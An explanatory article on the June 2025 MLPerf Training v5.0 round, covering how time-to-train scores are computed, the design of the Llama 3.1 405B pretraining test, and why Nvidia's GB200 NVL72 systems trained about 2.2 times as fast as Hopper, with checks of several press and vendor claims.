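# MLPerf Training v5.0 (June 2025): the Llama 3.1 405B test and the first GB200 NVL72 results

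## What does MLPerf Training measure, and who took part in June 2025?

The MLPerf Training benchmark measures how long a computer system takes to train an AI model to a fixed level of quality. MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, holds a round about twice a year. Chip designers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results for review. The first round was in 2018, and the twelfth, version 5.0, came out on 4 June 2025.

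MLPerf's founders wanted a common benchmark like those introduced for microprocessors and databases in the 1980s. Earlier speed claims for AI hardware were hard to compare because vendors trained slightly different models under the same name. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the paper that set out the design, Mattson, Cheng and colleagues counted at least five variants of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

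### Training, pretraining and fine-tuning

Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. The system feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with the next batch. Most language models are trained to predict the next token in text that has been cut into tokens (words or parts of words).

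Pretraining is the long stage in which a model learns from a very large and general body of text, and it accounts for most of the computation. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower purpose, for instance by training it on a company's own documents. Genkina points out in the IEEE Spectrum article *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that the word "pretraining" is misleading, since no separate stage called training follows it.

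That computation is far too much for one chip. Training Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, took a combined 6.4 million hours of H100 GPU time, according to Nvidia. GPUs are processors that do many calculations in parallel, and the H100 belongs to Hopper, the generation of Nvidia data-center GPUs before Blackwell. A single H100 would have needed about 730 years. If splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency, 8,192 of them would take about 33 days.

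The simplest way to spread training across GPUs is to give each one a copy of the model and a share of every batch. After each step, the GPUs exchange their corrections so all copies stay the same. A model too large for one GPU's memory has to be split across several, which adds more communication. In both cases, GPUs spend part of their time communicating, so doubling their number does not quite halve the training time.

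More GPUs also usually mean larger batches, and a model trained with larger batches may need to see more data before it reaches the same quality. In the first MLPerf round, Mattson and colleagues report, ResNet-50 reached its target after about 64 passes through the training data with batches of some 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000, it could take more than 80 passes, or about 30% more computation. A system that processes more images per second may therefore shorten training by less than its speed suggests. Calculating with fewer digits has a similar effect. It is faster, but the damage to the model may show only late in training, if at all.

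For these reasons MLPerf scores time to train rather than raw processing speed. Time to train is the number of minutes from the start of the timed run until the model reaches the set quality target. A shortcut that speeds up processing but keeps the model from reaching the target therefore does not improve the score.

### How a log becomes a score

Every run writes a log with a time stamp, in milliseconds, at each important point. In a guide to reproducing its v5.0 scores, Nvidia works through the log of one fine-tuning run. The target in this test is an error of 0.925 or less on text held back from training. The last check in the log found 0.92474, and the run stopped. The score comes from two markers, run_start and run_stop:

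1745067009420 − 1745066917961 = 91,459 milliseconds = 1.524 minutes

The clock starts after initialization. In the same log, initialization began 148.7 seconds before the timed run, longer than the timed run itself lasted. Mattson and colleagues give two reasons for excluding this time. Start-up time depends on things like diagnostics and the job queue, so a buyer can learn little about the hardware from it. Preparing the software also takes a tiny share of a training job that lasts weeks, but could take up most of the measured time in a benchmark that lasts minutes. Their original rules excluded at most 20 minutes for creating the model, to discourage preparation too slow for practical use. One-off conversion of the data into a convenient format is also excluded.

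Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the model sees the data, so two identical runs can take different amounts of time to reach the target. Nvidia's example was slightly lucky, finishing after roughly 3,000 training samples when the average is between 3,100 and 3,200. Submitters therefore repeat each test a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. The required number of runs varies by test. For an earlier round, Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction* lists a minimum of 40 for medical image segmentation but only three for the large language model, where each run is expensive. With three runs, the result is the time of the middle one.

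MLCommons also limits the effect of luck on the results. According to its official results page, *MLPerf Training*, if a run needs fewer passes through the data than the reference version does with the same settings, its time is normalized to the expected number. MLCommons still puts the remaining error very roughly at plus or minus 2.5% for imaging tests and plus or minus 5% for the others, so two systems that finish a language test in 10.0 and 10.3 minutes are best treated as tied.

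### Which results can be compared

MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone must train the same model, so that differences in training time come from the hardware and software. Submitters may rewrite the code for their own machines if the mathematics stays equivalent to the reference version, and they may adjust a restricted list of settings, such as batch size. The open division allows a different model or training method, so submitters can use it to show new ideas, but its results are a poor basis for comparing machines.

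Small changes in settings can make a large difference to a result, and wealthy companies can afford to search for good ones. To reduce this advantage, the original rules let a submitter adopt a rival's settings during the review period and run the test again, with no other change to hardware or software. Submitters have to publish their code and logs, and other participants check them before the results come out. MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates a result later, and keeps a public list of such changes.

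Each result also carries an availability label. "Available" systems contain only parts that customers can buy or rent. "Preview" systems must qualify as available by the next round. A third category covers experimental and internal equipment. In June 2025, every processor was in the available category.

The number of GPUs matters as much as any of these labels, because MLPerf sets no limit on the size of a system and a company can often shorten its time by using a bigger one. The results list the processor count beside each time, and a fair comparison of two chips needs similar counts. MLPerf gives no overall score across the tests, because any weighting would suit some users and not others, and because many companies enter only some tests.

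### The June 2025 round

The round drew 201 results, a record according to MLCommons, from 20 organizations. Three of them, AMD, Google Cloud and Nvidia, entered AI chips of their own design. Eight mainly sell servers and other equipment: ASUSTeK, Cisco, Dell, GigaComputing, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo, Quanta Cloud Technology and Supermicro. Another six rent out computing power: CoreWeave, IBM, Lambda, Nebius, Oracle and SCITIX. The other three, Krai, MangoBoost and TinyCorp, are smaller technology firms. AMD, IBM, MangoBoost, Nebius and SCITIX took part for the first time, though other companies had entered machines with AMD GPUs in previous years.

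Most of the 20 entrants used Nvidia GPUs, as xpu.pub's *AMD Emerges to Challenge Nvidia on MLPerf Training* notes, so many of the results compare one company's chips in different systems. The entries contained 12 different processors, a few of them desktop graphics cards. Five had become publicly available since the previous round six months earlier: AMD's MI300X and MI325X, Nvidia's B200 and GB200, and Google's Trillium. The number of entries that linked several servers grew more than 1.8-fold.

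The suite had seven tests, listed here with the targets that MLCommons set for them.

| Test and model | What the model learns to do | Quality target |
|---|---|---|
| Language model pretraining (Llama 3.1 405B) | Predict the next token in web text | Log perplexity of 5.6 |
| Language model fine-tuning (Llama 2 70B) | Summarize government reports | Cross-entropy loss of 0.925 |
| Language processing (BERT-large) | Fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles | 72% accuracy |
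| Image generation (Stable Diffusion v2) | Produce pictures from captions | Set scores for image quality and match to the caption |
| Object detection (RetinaNet) | Find and label objects in photographs | 34% mean average precision |
| Recommendation (DLRM-dcnv2) | Predict which advertisements people click | 0.8032 on a ranking measure (AUC) |
| Graph neural network (R-GAT) | Classify the points of a large network of linked data | 72% accuracy |

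Log perplexity and cross-entropy loss both measure the average error of a language model's predictions, so lower is better. The new pretraining test replaced one built on GPT-3. It requires by far the most computation of the seven tests.

Genkina counts six tests but omits BERT, an older language model. MLCommons and Nvidia both include it, so the correct count is seven. In the next round, in November 2025, a smaller Llama model replaced BERT and Flux.1 replaced Stable Diffusion, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025).

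Companies choose which tests to enter. Google entered its Trillium chip only for image generation, and AMD entered only the fine-tuning test. Only Nvidia's platform had results on all seven tests, and every result on the new pretraining test came from its GPUs, as Nvidia pointed out. A chip with no result on a test may still be fast, but buyers have no reviewed evidence of its speed on that test.

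On systems with eight processors, the image-generation test ran 2.28 times as fast as in the previous round six months earlier, and the fine-tuning test ran 2.10 times as fast. Better chips and better software both contributed to these gains. Results on the older tests improved less.

### Price, reliability and energy

Time to train does not account for the cost of the machine. Mattson and colleagues considered adding a common measure of scale, such as price or power, but could not define one that applied across rented, purchased and unreleased systems. The processor count serves as a rough substitute.

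MLPerf also doesn't measure reliability over long periods. A large pretraining job can run for weeks, during which parts fail and the operators have to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. MLPerf runs are much shorter, so a system that breaks down every two days could still get an excellent score. Nvidia's published settings for a 512-GPU run of the pretraining test, for example, allow three hours.

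MLPerf Training also has an optional energy measurement. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Submitters record the power draw of every server throughout the timed run, add the power draw of the network equipment (estimated if necessary), and total the energy used between run_start and run_stop. The method excludes separate storage machines and cooling supplied by the building.

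A faster system can use more energy for the same job. Firmus' *MLPerf® Training V4.0* gives MLCommons-verified results for the fine-tuning test, which the data-center company ran in 2024 on H100 systems of different sizes. Eight GPUs took 29.1 minutes and used 12.1 megajoules. A system with 512 GPUs was nearly 14 times as fast, at 2.1 minutes, but used almost four times the energy, at 46.6 megajoules. Total machine time rose from about 233 to about 1,077 GPU-minutes (the number of GPUs multiplied by the minutes they ran).

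Only Lenovo submitted power measurements in June 2025, so vendors cannot be compared on power use. The one widely reported figure from Lenovo's entry also appears to be wrong. Genkina reports that fine-tuning a language model on two Blackwell GPUs took 6.11 gigajoules, or 1,698 kilowatt-hours, and likens this to heating a small home for a winter. The conversion to kilowatt-hours is correct, but the gigajoule figure is not believable.

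Power is energy divided by time. Nvidia's own entry with eight Blackwell GPUs finished the fine-tuning test in 11.14 minutes, or 668 seconds. If Lenovo's machine took about as long, then:

6.11 gigajoules ÷ 668 seconds ≈ 9.1 megawatts

6.11 megajoules ÷ 668 seconds ≈ 9.1 kilowatts

Tschand and colleagues estimate that the largest MLPerf Training entries, which used more than 10,000 GPUs, drew roughly nine megawatts. For one eight-GPU server, nine kilowatts is reasonable. Lenovo's exact time hardly matters here, since even an hour-long run would have needed 1.7 megawatts.

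The verified H100 figures also support correcting the unit from gigajoules to megajoules. If Lenovo's server had used 6.11 gigajoules, that would be about 500 times as much energy as Firmus' eight older GPUs used on the same test, and 131 times as much as Firmus' 512 GPUs used. A figure of 6.11 megajoules is about half what the eight GPUs used, which fits a newer chip that draws more power but finishes much sooner. The reported unit is almost certainly off by a factor of 1,000, which means the run used about 1.7 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a small electric heater uses in an hour.

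The number of GPUs also looks wrong. The energy figure cannot confirm this, because two GPUs would take about four times as long as eight and use about the same total energy. But xpu.pub describes the power entry as an eight-GPU system, and Lenovo Press' *Lenovo Strengthens AI Leadership with Standout MLPerf Training 5.0 Results* (2025) lists a single Blackwell machine in the round, a server with eight B200s. xpu.pub gives the chip as the GB200, but Lenovo is the better source on its own server.

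## What does the Llama 3.1 405B test ask a machine to do?

The 405B test measures how long a system takes to adapt a finished language model to an unfamiliar set of tokens. Meta released the model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024, and it has about 405 billion weights. Every run starts from Meta's weights, switches the model to a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and continues pretraining on web text until the predictions reach a fixed quality. This takes a tiny fraction of the training that Meta gave the model.

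### Why MLCommons replaced GPT-3

MLCommons added a pretraining test based on OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022. Training on systems with more than 10,000 chips later became over three times faster, according to MLCommons' account of the new test, but the model fell out of date. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and can process at most 2,048 tokens of text at once, a limit called its context length. The new test uses a context length of 8,192 tokens.

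GPT-3 also lacks three techniques that later models use:

- RMSNorm (root mean square layer normalization) rescales the numbers that pass between a model's layers, which keeps the training of large models stable.
- Rotary position embedding encodes a token's place in the text by rotating the vectors that represent it.
- Grouped-query attention saves memory in the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The 128 "attention heads" in each layer of Llama 3.1 405B share eight sets of data, where older designs give each head its own.

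In July 2024 MLCommons received a proposal to switch to Llama 3.1 405B and set up a task force to compare the options. The task force wanted a model similar in design and scale to the best models of the time. It also needed one that every participant could download, with a public description detailed enough to reproduce the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the architecture and training settings, and Meta let MLCommons members use the weights for benchmarking.

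The model's size makes the test expensive to enter. At two bytes each, the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of ten 80-gigabyte H100s. Training needs several times as much memory, because the system also stores corrections and running averages for every weight. MLCommons puts the smallest system entered in June 2025 at 256 GPUs, and Nvidia lists an entry of its own with that number, though Genkina gives the minimum as 512. Even so, according to MLCommons (2025), the test drew more submissions in its first round than the GPT-3 test had in earlier ones.

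### Why runs start from a finished model

Training either model from scratch would take far too long for a benchmark. For the GPT-3 test, the organizers first trained the model from random weights until it was stable, and submitters continued from that checkpoint. MLCommons writes that this preparation took about 12.6 trillion tokens, which is almost certainly a misprint for 12.6 billion. The checkpoint came from 4,000 training steps, each with 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

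4,000 × 1,536 × 2,048 ≈ 12.6 billion tokens

A run of 12.6 trillion tokens would have been about four-fifths as long as Meta's entire pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B.

The task force tried the same approach with Llama and trained a checkpoint on 32 billion tokens. Runs that continued from it varied too much in how quickly they improved, probably because the model was still at a very early stage. A difference between two machines could easily have been due to chance.

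Meta's finished model gave much steadier results, but the task force believed it was too well trained to learn anything new from the test's training text, so there would be no improvement to time. That text is C4, a collection of cleaned English web text that the GPT-3 test also used.

The task force solved this by replacing Meta's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, with the Mixtral 8x22B tokenizer, which has 32,000. A tokenizer turns each piece of text into a number, and the model looks that number up in its embedding table, which has one row of weights per token. Submitters load only the first 32,000 of the table's 128,256 rows. Meta trained those rows for its own tokens, but most of them correspond to different pieces of text under the new tokenizer. The model therefore has to relearn its vocabulary, although the layers that hold nearly all its weights are already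 well trained.

The smaller vocabulary probably also explains why Genkina calls the model "Llama 3.1 403B". From the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each of the 126 layers has about 3.188 billion weights, or 401.65 billion in total. The embedding table has 16,384 weights per row, and an output layer of the same size turns the model's results back into tokens. If both shrink to 32,000 rows, the count falls by about 3 billion:

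Meta's model: 401.65 billion + 2 × 128,256 × 16,384 ≈ 405.9 billion

Model in the test: 401.65 billion + 2 × 32,000 × 16,384 ≈ 402.7 billion

### What the quality target means

A run ends when the model reaches a log perplexity of 5.6 or less on text held back from training. The system looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all *n* tokens:

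log perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Raising the number *e* to this power gives the perplexity, which is easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Case | Log perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing among 32,000 tokens | 10.4 | 32,000 |
| Target of the 405B test | 5.6 | about 270 |
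| Target of the GPT-3 test | 2.69 | about 15 |

The two tests split text into tokens differently, so their targets are not strictly comparable, but that cannot explain an 18-fold gap. At the end of a run, the 405B model is much worse at predicting text than GPT-3 was in the old test, and much worse than the model Meta released. The test deliberately damages the model by swapping its tokenizer, then stops the run when the model has partly recovered. Nobody uses the resulting model afterwards, so the target only has to mark the same point for every participant.

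### A fixed recipe

After about every 377 million tokens of training, the system checks the model on 5,760 sequences, or about 47 million tokens. The task force kept this set small to save time. Checking the model on a text takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so the checks add only about 4% to the total computation.

Cost also shaped the other rules. MLCommons requires only three runs, as it did with GPT-3, and bars submitters from searching for better settings or borrowing a rival's. It fixes most settings and uses formulas to calculate a few others from the batch size.

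One of these is the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the weights. It starts near zero, rises during warm-up and then slowly declines. The test takes this schedule from Meta's much longer training run, and MLCommons enforces it to the exact step. Hong describes a run under the v5.1 rules in *llama 3.1 405b compliance checker issue*, with 1,008 sequences per batch and a warm-up of 9,143 steps. The automatic checker rejected the log because the declining phase was listed as 1,362,287 steps instead of the 1,362,286 given by the formula.

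Actual runs last only a few hundred steps. Nvidia's settings for its 512-GPU system cap the run at 450 steps of 896 sequences each. For that batch size, the formula gives a warm-up of about 10,300 steps, so the learning rate never exceeds about 4% of its planned peak.

In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (June 2026), Hewlett Packard Enterprise describes open-division runs on a single Nvidia rack that show how much this slows the test. Cutting the warm-up to 150 steps reduced the time from 475 minutes to 158, and using smaller batches as well reduced it to 50. Closed-division entrants cannot make such changes, so the comparison between their machines remains fair. But the time depends heavily on the recipe, and a company training a model for its own use would choose a better one.

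### How much training does a run contain?

Nvidia's result with 512 GPUs in GB200 systems allows an estimate. The run took 121.09 minutes, and Nvidia gives the speed as up to 1,960 teraflops, or 1.96 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which must be a figure for each GPU:

512 × 1.96 × 10¹⁵ × 121.09 × 60 ≈ 7.3 × 10²¹ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections:

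6 × 405 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.43 × 10¹² operations per token

7.3 × 10²¹ ÷ 2.43 × 10¹² ≈ 3.0 billion tokens

The rule leaves out part of the attention computation, and including it lowers the estimate to about 2.8 billion tokens. This is consistent with Nvidia's limit of 450 steps, or 450 × 896 × 8,192 ≈ 3.3 billion tokens. The run must have taken roughly 400 steps of about 18 seconds each.

Meta's researchers report that the original pretraining used 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An MLPerf run is about one five-thousandth as large by either measure. At the speed of Nvidia's entry, 512 GPUs would need about 438 days to complete the original pretraining.

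A score of 27 minutes on this test therefore does not mean that anyone trained Llama 3.1 405B in 27 minutes. People often word this loosely, even the organizers. For example, in a statement that Nebius published, MLPerf's head, David Kanter, praised the company's "achievement of training Llama 3.1 405B".

The old test also covered only a short stretch of training. Salvator's *Acing the Test* gives its length as one billion tokens, which comes to about 10²¹ operations for a model of GPT-3's size. The new test requires roughly seven times as much computation.

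A run of around 3 billion tokens includes about eight quality checks and can end only at one of them. A run that narrowly misses the target has to continue to the next check, which adds about an eighth to its time. Taking the middle time from three runs reduces this effect but does not remove it, so small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is faster.

### What can such a short run measure?

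A short run is enough to measure processing speed. Each step trains a model of nearly full size on sequences as long as those in the main part of Meta's pretraining. The GPUs have to split the model, exchange data and combine their corrections as they would in a longer job. If the machine is working properly, step 400,000 should take about as long as step 400. A buyer can therefore use the result to estimate how long a real training job would take, provided the estimate uses tokens per second rather than the minutes in the results table. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, lists MLPerf's Llama 3.1 405B training in its *Benchmark Overview*, a set of tests with rules for adapting the code to proposed machines.

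Like other MLPerf tests, this one is too short to show how a system handles breakdowns, which are common in a job of Meta's size. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, and its researchers attribute 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. In six cases the hardware silently corrupted data. An MLPerf run also does not need to save checkpoints along the way, whereas Meta's system had to save them regularly, in bursts that briefly used all the capacity of its storage network.

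The test is also a weak check on low-precision arithmetic. The quality target would expose a number format so coarse that it disrupts training within 3 billion tokens, but subtler damage would probably go undetected with a target as easy as 5.6. The test leaves out the later stage in which Meta extended the context length to 128,000 tokens, which required a different way of dividing the work among GPUs.

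### Later language-model tests

Few companies can spare 256 GPUs for a benchmark, so for version 5.1 MLCommons replaced BERT with Llama 3.1 8B. This model is from the same family as the 405B model but has 8 billion weights and can train on a single server. insideHPC reports that the new test drew 15% more submissions than the one it replaced.

The 8B test starts from random weights, so it can use Llama's own tokenizer. Its target is a log perplexity of 3.3, or a perplexity of about 27, so the small model ends its run predicting C4 text far better than the 405B model does at the end of its own.

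AMD, which led the development of the 8B test, adds that starting from random weights spares companies from converting a checkpoint if their training software differs from the reference version. MLCommons wrote the 405B reference version in Nvidia's NeMo software and tested it on H100s. It used NeMo again for the 8B test, but tested that code on both Nvidia and AMD chips.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Meta's researchers chose this design to keep training stable. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts. This saves computation, but GPUs holding different parts have to pass tokens back and forth. The 405B test does not measure how well a machine handles that traffic. MLPerf Training v6.0, in June 2026, added two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

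MLCommons kept the 405B test in version 6.0. Nvidia lists a best time of 7.07 minutes for it, on 8,192 GPUs in GB200 systems. The DeepSeek-V3 test took 2.02 minutes on the same number of newer GPUs.

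## How fast were the first GB200 NVL72 systems, and why?

On the 405B test, GB200 NVL72 systems trained about 2.2 times as fast as systems with the same number of Hopper GPUs. Nvidia lists training times of 121.09 minutes for 512 Blackwell GPUs and 269.12 minutes for 512 Hopper GPUs.

A GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized computer with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, spread across 18 nodes, small servers with four GPUs each. NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs, joins all 72. In Hopper systems, NVLink usually joined only eight GPUs, and traffic to any others had to cross a slower data-center network.

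### The Carina results

CoreWeave, IBM and Nvidia jointly entered the round's largest Blackwell system. They ran the test on Carina, a cluster CoreWeave built for IBM. CoreWeave published times for five system sizes, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from those times.

| GPUs | Time to train (minutes) | GPU-minutes | Scaling efficiency from 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 121.1 | 62,000 | – |
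| 1,024 | 62.1 | 63,600 | 98% |
| 1,536 | 42.46 | 65,200 | 95% |
| 2,048 | 32.6 | 66,800 | 93% |
| 2,496 | 27.33 | 68,200 | 91% |

Scaling efficiency is the speedup gained by adding GPUs, divided by the speedup that perfect scaling would give. For the largest system:

Actual speedup: 121.1 ÷ 27.33 = 4.43

Perfect speedup: 2,496 ÷ 512 = 4.875

Scaling efficiency: 4.43 ÷ 4.875 = 91%

The 512-GPU time is almost identical to the 121.09 minutes that Nvidia lists, but Nvidia's published settings for that size are for a different machine, Tyche. Two separate results would rarely agree so closely on a test with an error of about 5%, so the two companies may be quoting the same result. If so, the baseline for the 91% figure may come from another machine.

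Genkina reports that Dave Salvator, Nvidia's director of accelerated computing products, credited the rack design for the nearly linear scaling, but Hopper scaled about as well over the same range. CoreWeave says its 2,048-GPU system was 2.15 times as fast as Nvidia's entry with 2,048 H100s, which implies that the H100 run took about 70 minutes. Since 512 Hopper GPUs took 269.12 minutes, Hopper's scaling efficiency was 96%, compared with 93% for Blackwell.

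The rack design still matters, because a GPU that calculates twice as fast has half as much time to exchange data. Blackwell therefore needs better connections than Hopper just to scale equally well.

### One copy of the model in each rack

Nvidia's software divides the model and the training text among the GPUs in four ways at once. These are the settings for 2,496 GPUs:

| Method | What it divides | Number of parts | When GPUs exchange data |
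|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | The large matrices inside each layer | 4 | Repeatedly within every layer |
| Context parallelism | Each sequence of 8,192 tokens | 2 | In every layer, to relate tokens in one half to those in the other |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of 126 layers | 8 | When a sequence moves from one group of layers to the next |
| Data parallelism | The batch of sequences | 39 | To combine weight corrections in each step |

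The first three methods together spread one copy of the model over 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 GPUs, which occupy one rack. Data parallelism runs 39 of these copies, for a total of 64 × 39 = 2,496 GPUs. The 512-GPU system splits the model the same way, with eight copies in eight racks.

The arrangement suits the hardware because some exchanges are more urgent than others. In tensor parallelism, each of four GPUs multiplies by its own quarter of a matrix, and none can continue until they have combined their results. Context parallelism causes similar waits. In a pipeline, a group of layers cannot start on a sequence until it receives the previous group's output. Data-parallel traffic is less urgent because the GPUs calculate corrections for the last layers first and can start sending them while calculating the rest.

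Nvidia therefore keeps the first three kinds of traffic on NVLink and lets only data-parallel traffic leave the rack, over a much slower network. In a later GB200 system at Microsoft Azure, NVLink carries up to 1,800 gigabytes per second for each GPU and the network between racks carries 100, according to azinheidarshenas (2026), in *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*. That system divided traffic the same way, and its GPUs spent only about 20 milliseconds of each 1.27-second step (1.6%) waiting for data from other racks.

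Nvidia had to change its training software to get this layout. The software numbers the GPUs and assigns them to groups in a fixed order. Under the older order, a 512-GPU system would have put the same layers from all eight copies into one rack, and every sequence would have crossed the slower network each time it moved between pipeline stages. The new order assigns data parallelism last, so each copy stays within one rack.

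### Why eight GPUs in each rack did no work

The layout uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack and leaves two nodes free, mainly for reliability, according to Nvidia. If a job needs all 18 nodes, one broken GPU makes the whole rack unusable for that job, whereas a spare node can replace one that fails. The 64 GPUs also divide evenly into the four-way, two-way and eight-way splits.

MLPerf counts only the GPUs used in a run. The 39 racks had room for 2,808 GPUs, so 312 were not used. An owner still has to pay for those, and if they sit idle, Blackwell's advantage over Hopper falls from 2.2 times per GPU used to about 2.0 times per GPU installed.

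### Keeping the GPUs busy

A GPU normally waits for a CPU to start each operation. Each delay is tiny, but a training step contains many operations, and the delays take up a larger share of the time on a faster GPU. CUDA Graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software, records a series of operations so that the CPU can launch them all together. Nvidia had previously recorded one graph per layer. For this round, it recorded a GPU's entire work on a sequence, including both the prediction and the calculation of corrections. This also let layers reuse the same memory. The gain is greatest on large systems, where each GPU has less work per step and fixed delays take up more of the time.

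Nvidia also overlapped more of the communication with calculation. It gave data transfers priority when they competed with arithmetic for the GPU, and moved some tensor-parallel transfers to separate copying circuits so that they would not occupy the arithmetic units. A new version of one attention routine ran 1.3 times as fast as before on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the length each GPU handles after the context split.

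Pipelines have a cost that these methods do not remove. Some GPUs have nothing to do while the first sequences of a step fill the pipeline and while the last ones leave it. Nvidia's settings for 512 GPUs reduce the waiting by cutting each of the eight pipeline stages into eight smaller pieces. Each copy of the model processes 112 sequences in a step. A standard formula gives the idle time as a share of the working time:

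(8 − 1) ÷ (112 × 8) = 0.8%

With 39 copies and a batch of about the same size, each copy would get only 23 sequences:

(8 − 1) ÷ (23 × 8) = 3.8%

On these assumptions, the pipeline alone explains about a third of the efficiency that the system loses between 512 and 2,496 GPUs.

### How close did Blackwell come to its peak speed?

Nvidia reports a training speed of up to 1,960 teraflops for each GPU. The chip's theoretical peak is much higher. Nvidia gives a peak of 15,000 teraflops for the later Blackwell Ultra GPU when it uses 4-bit numbers. Ordinary Blackwell is two-thirds as fast at this, and half as fast again with the 8-bit numbers that Nvidia used for most of the June 2025 run:

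15,000 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 2 = 5,000 teraflops

1,960 ÷ 5,000 = 39%

Hopper came closer to its peak speed than Blackwell did. Blackwell was 2.2 times as fast, so Hopper must have reached about 880 teraflops, or 45% of Nvidia's stated 8-bit peak of 1,979 for the H100. On paper Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as Hopper, so software had not yet turned all of Blackwell's extra capacity into training speed. Some of the shortfall was deliberate. For example, Nvidia still used slower 16-bit numbers in part of the attention calculation.

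### Which chip set the fastest time?

The largest Blackwell system took 27.33 minutes on the 405B test. Nvidia lists 20.8 minutes as its best time on that test in the round, but does not name the chip. Genkina therefore cannot be right that Blackwell had the fastest time on every test.

xpu.pub would seem to offer an explanation, since it reports that CoreWeave used up to 8,192 Blackwell GPUs. CoreWeave itself gives 2,496 as its maximum, however, and so does Nvidia. In November 2025 Nvidia also described a new 10-minute result as 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell entry of the previous round. This puts the earlier result at about 27 minutes. If Blackwell had set the 20.8-minute time, the improvement would have been only 2.1 times.

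The 20.8-minute record was almost certainly set on 8,192 H100s. xpu.pub reports that Nvidia entered Hopper systems of up to that size, and Genkina also gives 8,192 as the largest number of GPUs on the test. Perfect scaling from Nvidia's 512-GPU Hopper result would give a time of 16.8 minutes, so 20.8 minutes means a scaling efficiency of 81%, which is reasonable for 16 times as many GPUs.

So Hopper won on time with more than three times as many GPUs, but needed far more machine time:

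Hopper: 8,192 × 20.8 ≈ 170,000 GPU-minutes

Blackwell: 2,496 × 27.33 ≈ 68,000 GPU-minutes

The 2.5-fold gap slightly overstates Blackwell's advantage, because the Hopper system was larger and lost more efficiency as a result. The 2.2-fold gap at 512 GPUs is a better comparison of the chips.

### CoreWeave's claims

The joint entry was the largest MLPerf Training submission on Blackwell systems, as the press release from CoreWeave (2025) says. CoreWeave's article on the results calls it the largest ever recorded, but several Hopper submissions used more GPUs. The Hopper system in the same round had 8,192, more than three times as many as the joint entry's 2,496. Nvidia had a system of 11,616 H100s in June 2024, as Wccftech reported, and CoreWeave itself had previously entered 3,584 H100s. The company argues that 2,496 Blackwell GPUs have the computing power of more than 5,000 H100s, but that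 is still less than the 8,192-GPU Hopper system.

The same release describes the entry as "34x larger than the only other submission from a cloud provider". This compares the entry's 2,496 GPUs with a single GB200 rack of 72, a ratio of about 34.7. But the smallest system on the 405B test had 256 GPUs, so the single rack must have run a different test. Other cloud companies ran the 405B test on Hopper, including Nebius, which used 512 and 1,024 GPUs. The joint system was 4.9 times as large as Nvidia's own 512-GPU Blackwell entry.

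CoreWeave also claims the fastest times at five system sizes, each at least twice as fast as comparable entries. Four of its comparisons are with Hopper systems, so they mainly reflect the difference between two generations of Nvidia chips and are weak evidence about CoreWeave's cloud service. CoreWeave compares its 1,536-GPU result with its own 512-GPU entry.

CoreWeave estimates that an H100 system of equal speed would need 156 racks instead of 39. This estimate is reasonable if each H100 rack holds 32 GPUs, as the company assumes. CoreWeave also says the denser racks save energy, but it submitted no power measurements, so the round provides no evidence for this.

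Every entry on the 405B test used Nvidia GPUs, so these results do not show a lead over other chipmakers. AMD and Google may not have entered because their systems were slower, because so large a run was too expensive, or because their software was not ready. The results are not enough to tell which of these reasons applied.

### What happened as Blackwell matured

xpu.pub found Blackwell's advantage of roughly two times over Hopper a little disappointing. Salvator told Genkina that Nvidia was "still fairly early in the Blackwell development life cycle" and that performance would probably improve. Later rounds proved him right.

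| Round | GPUs | Time to train (minutes) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0, June 2025 | 2,496 Blackwell | 27.33 | 68,200 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.79 | 48,100 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | 51,200 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | 4,096 Blackwell Ultra | 9.77 | 40,000 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | 8,192 Blackwell | 7.07 | 57,900 |

In five months, the training speed of each Blackwell GPU rose by 42%. Nvidia attributes this to general software improvements and to NVFP4, its 4-bit number format, but does not give the share of each. Blackwell can do twice as many operations per clock cycle with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. But 4-bit numbers are much less precise, and Nvidia switched back to 8-bit arithmetic for the last few steps to improve the model's accuracy.

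Because the test's target is easy, reaching it is only weak evidence that 4-bit training works for a full-length job. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* offers better evidence, reporting that the company has used NVFP4 to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights.

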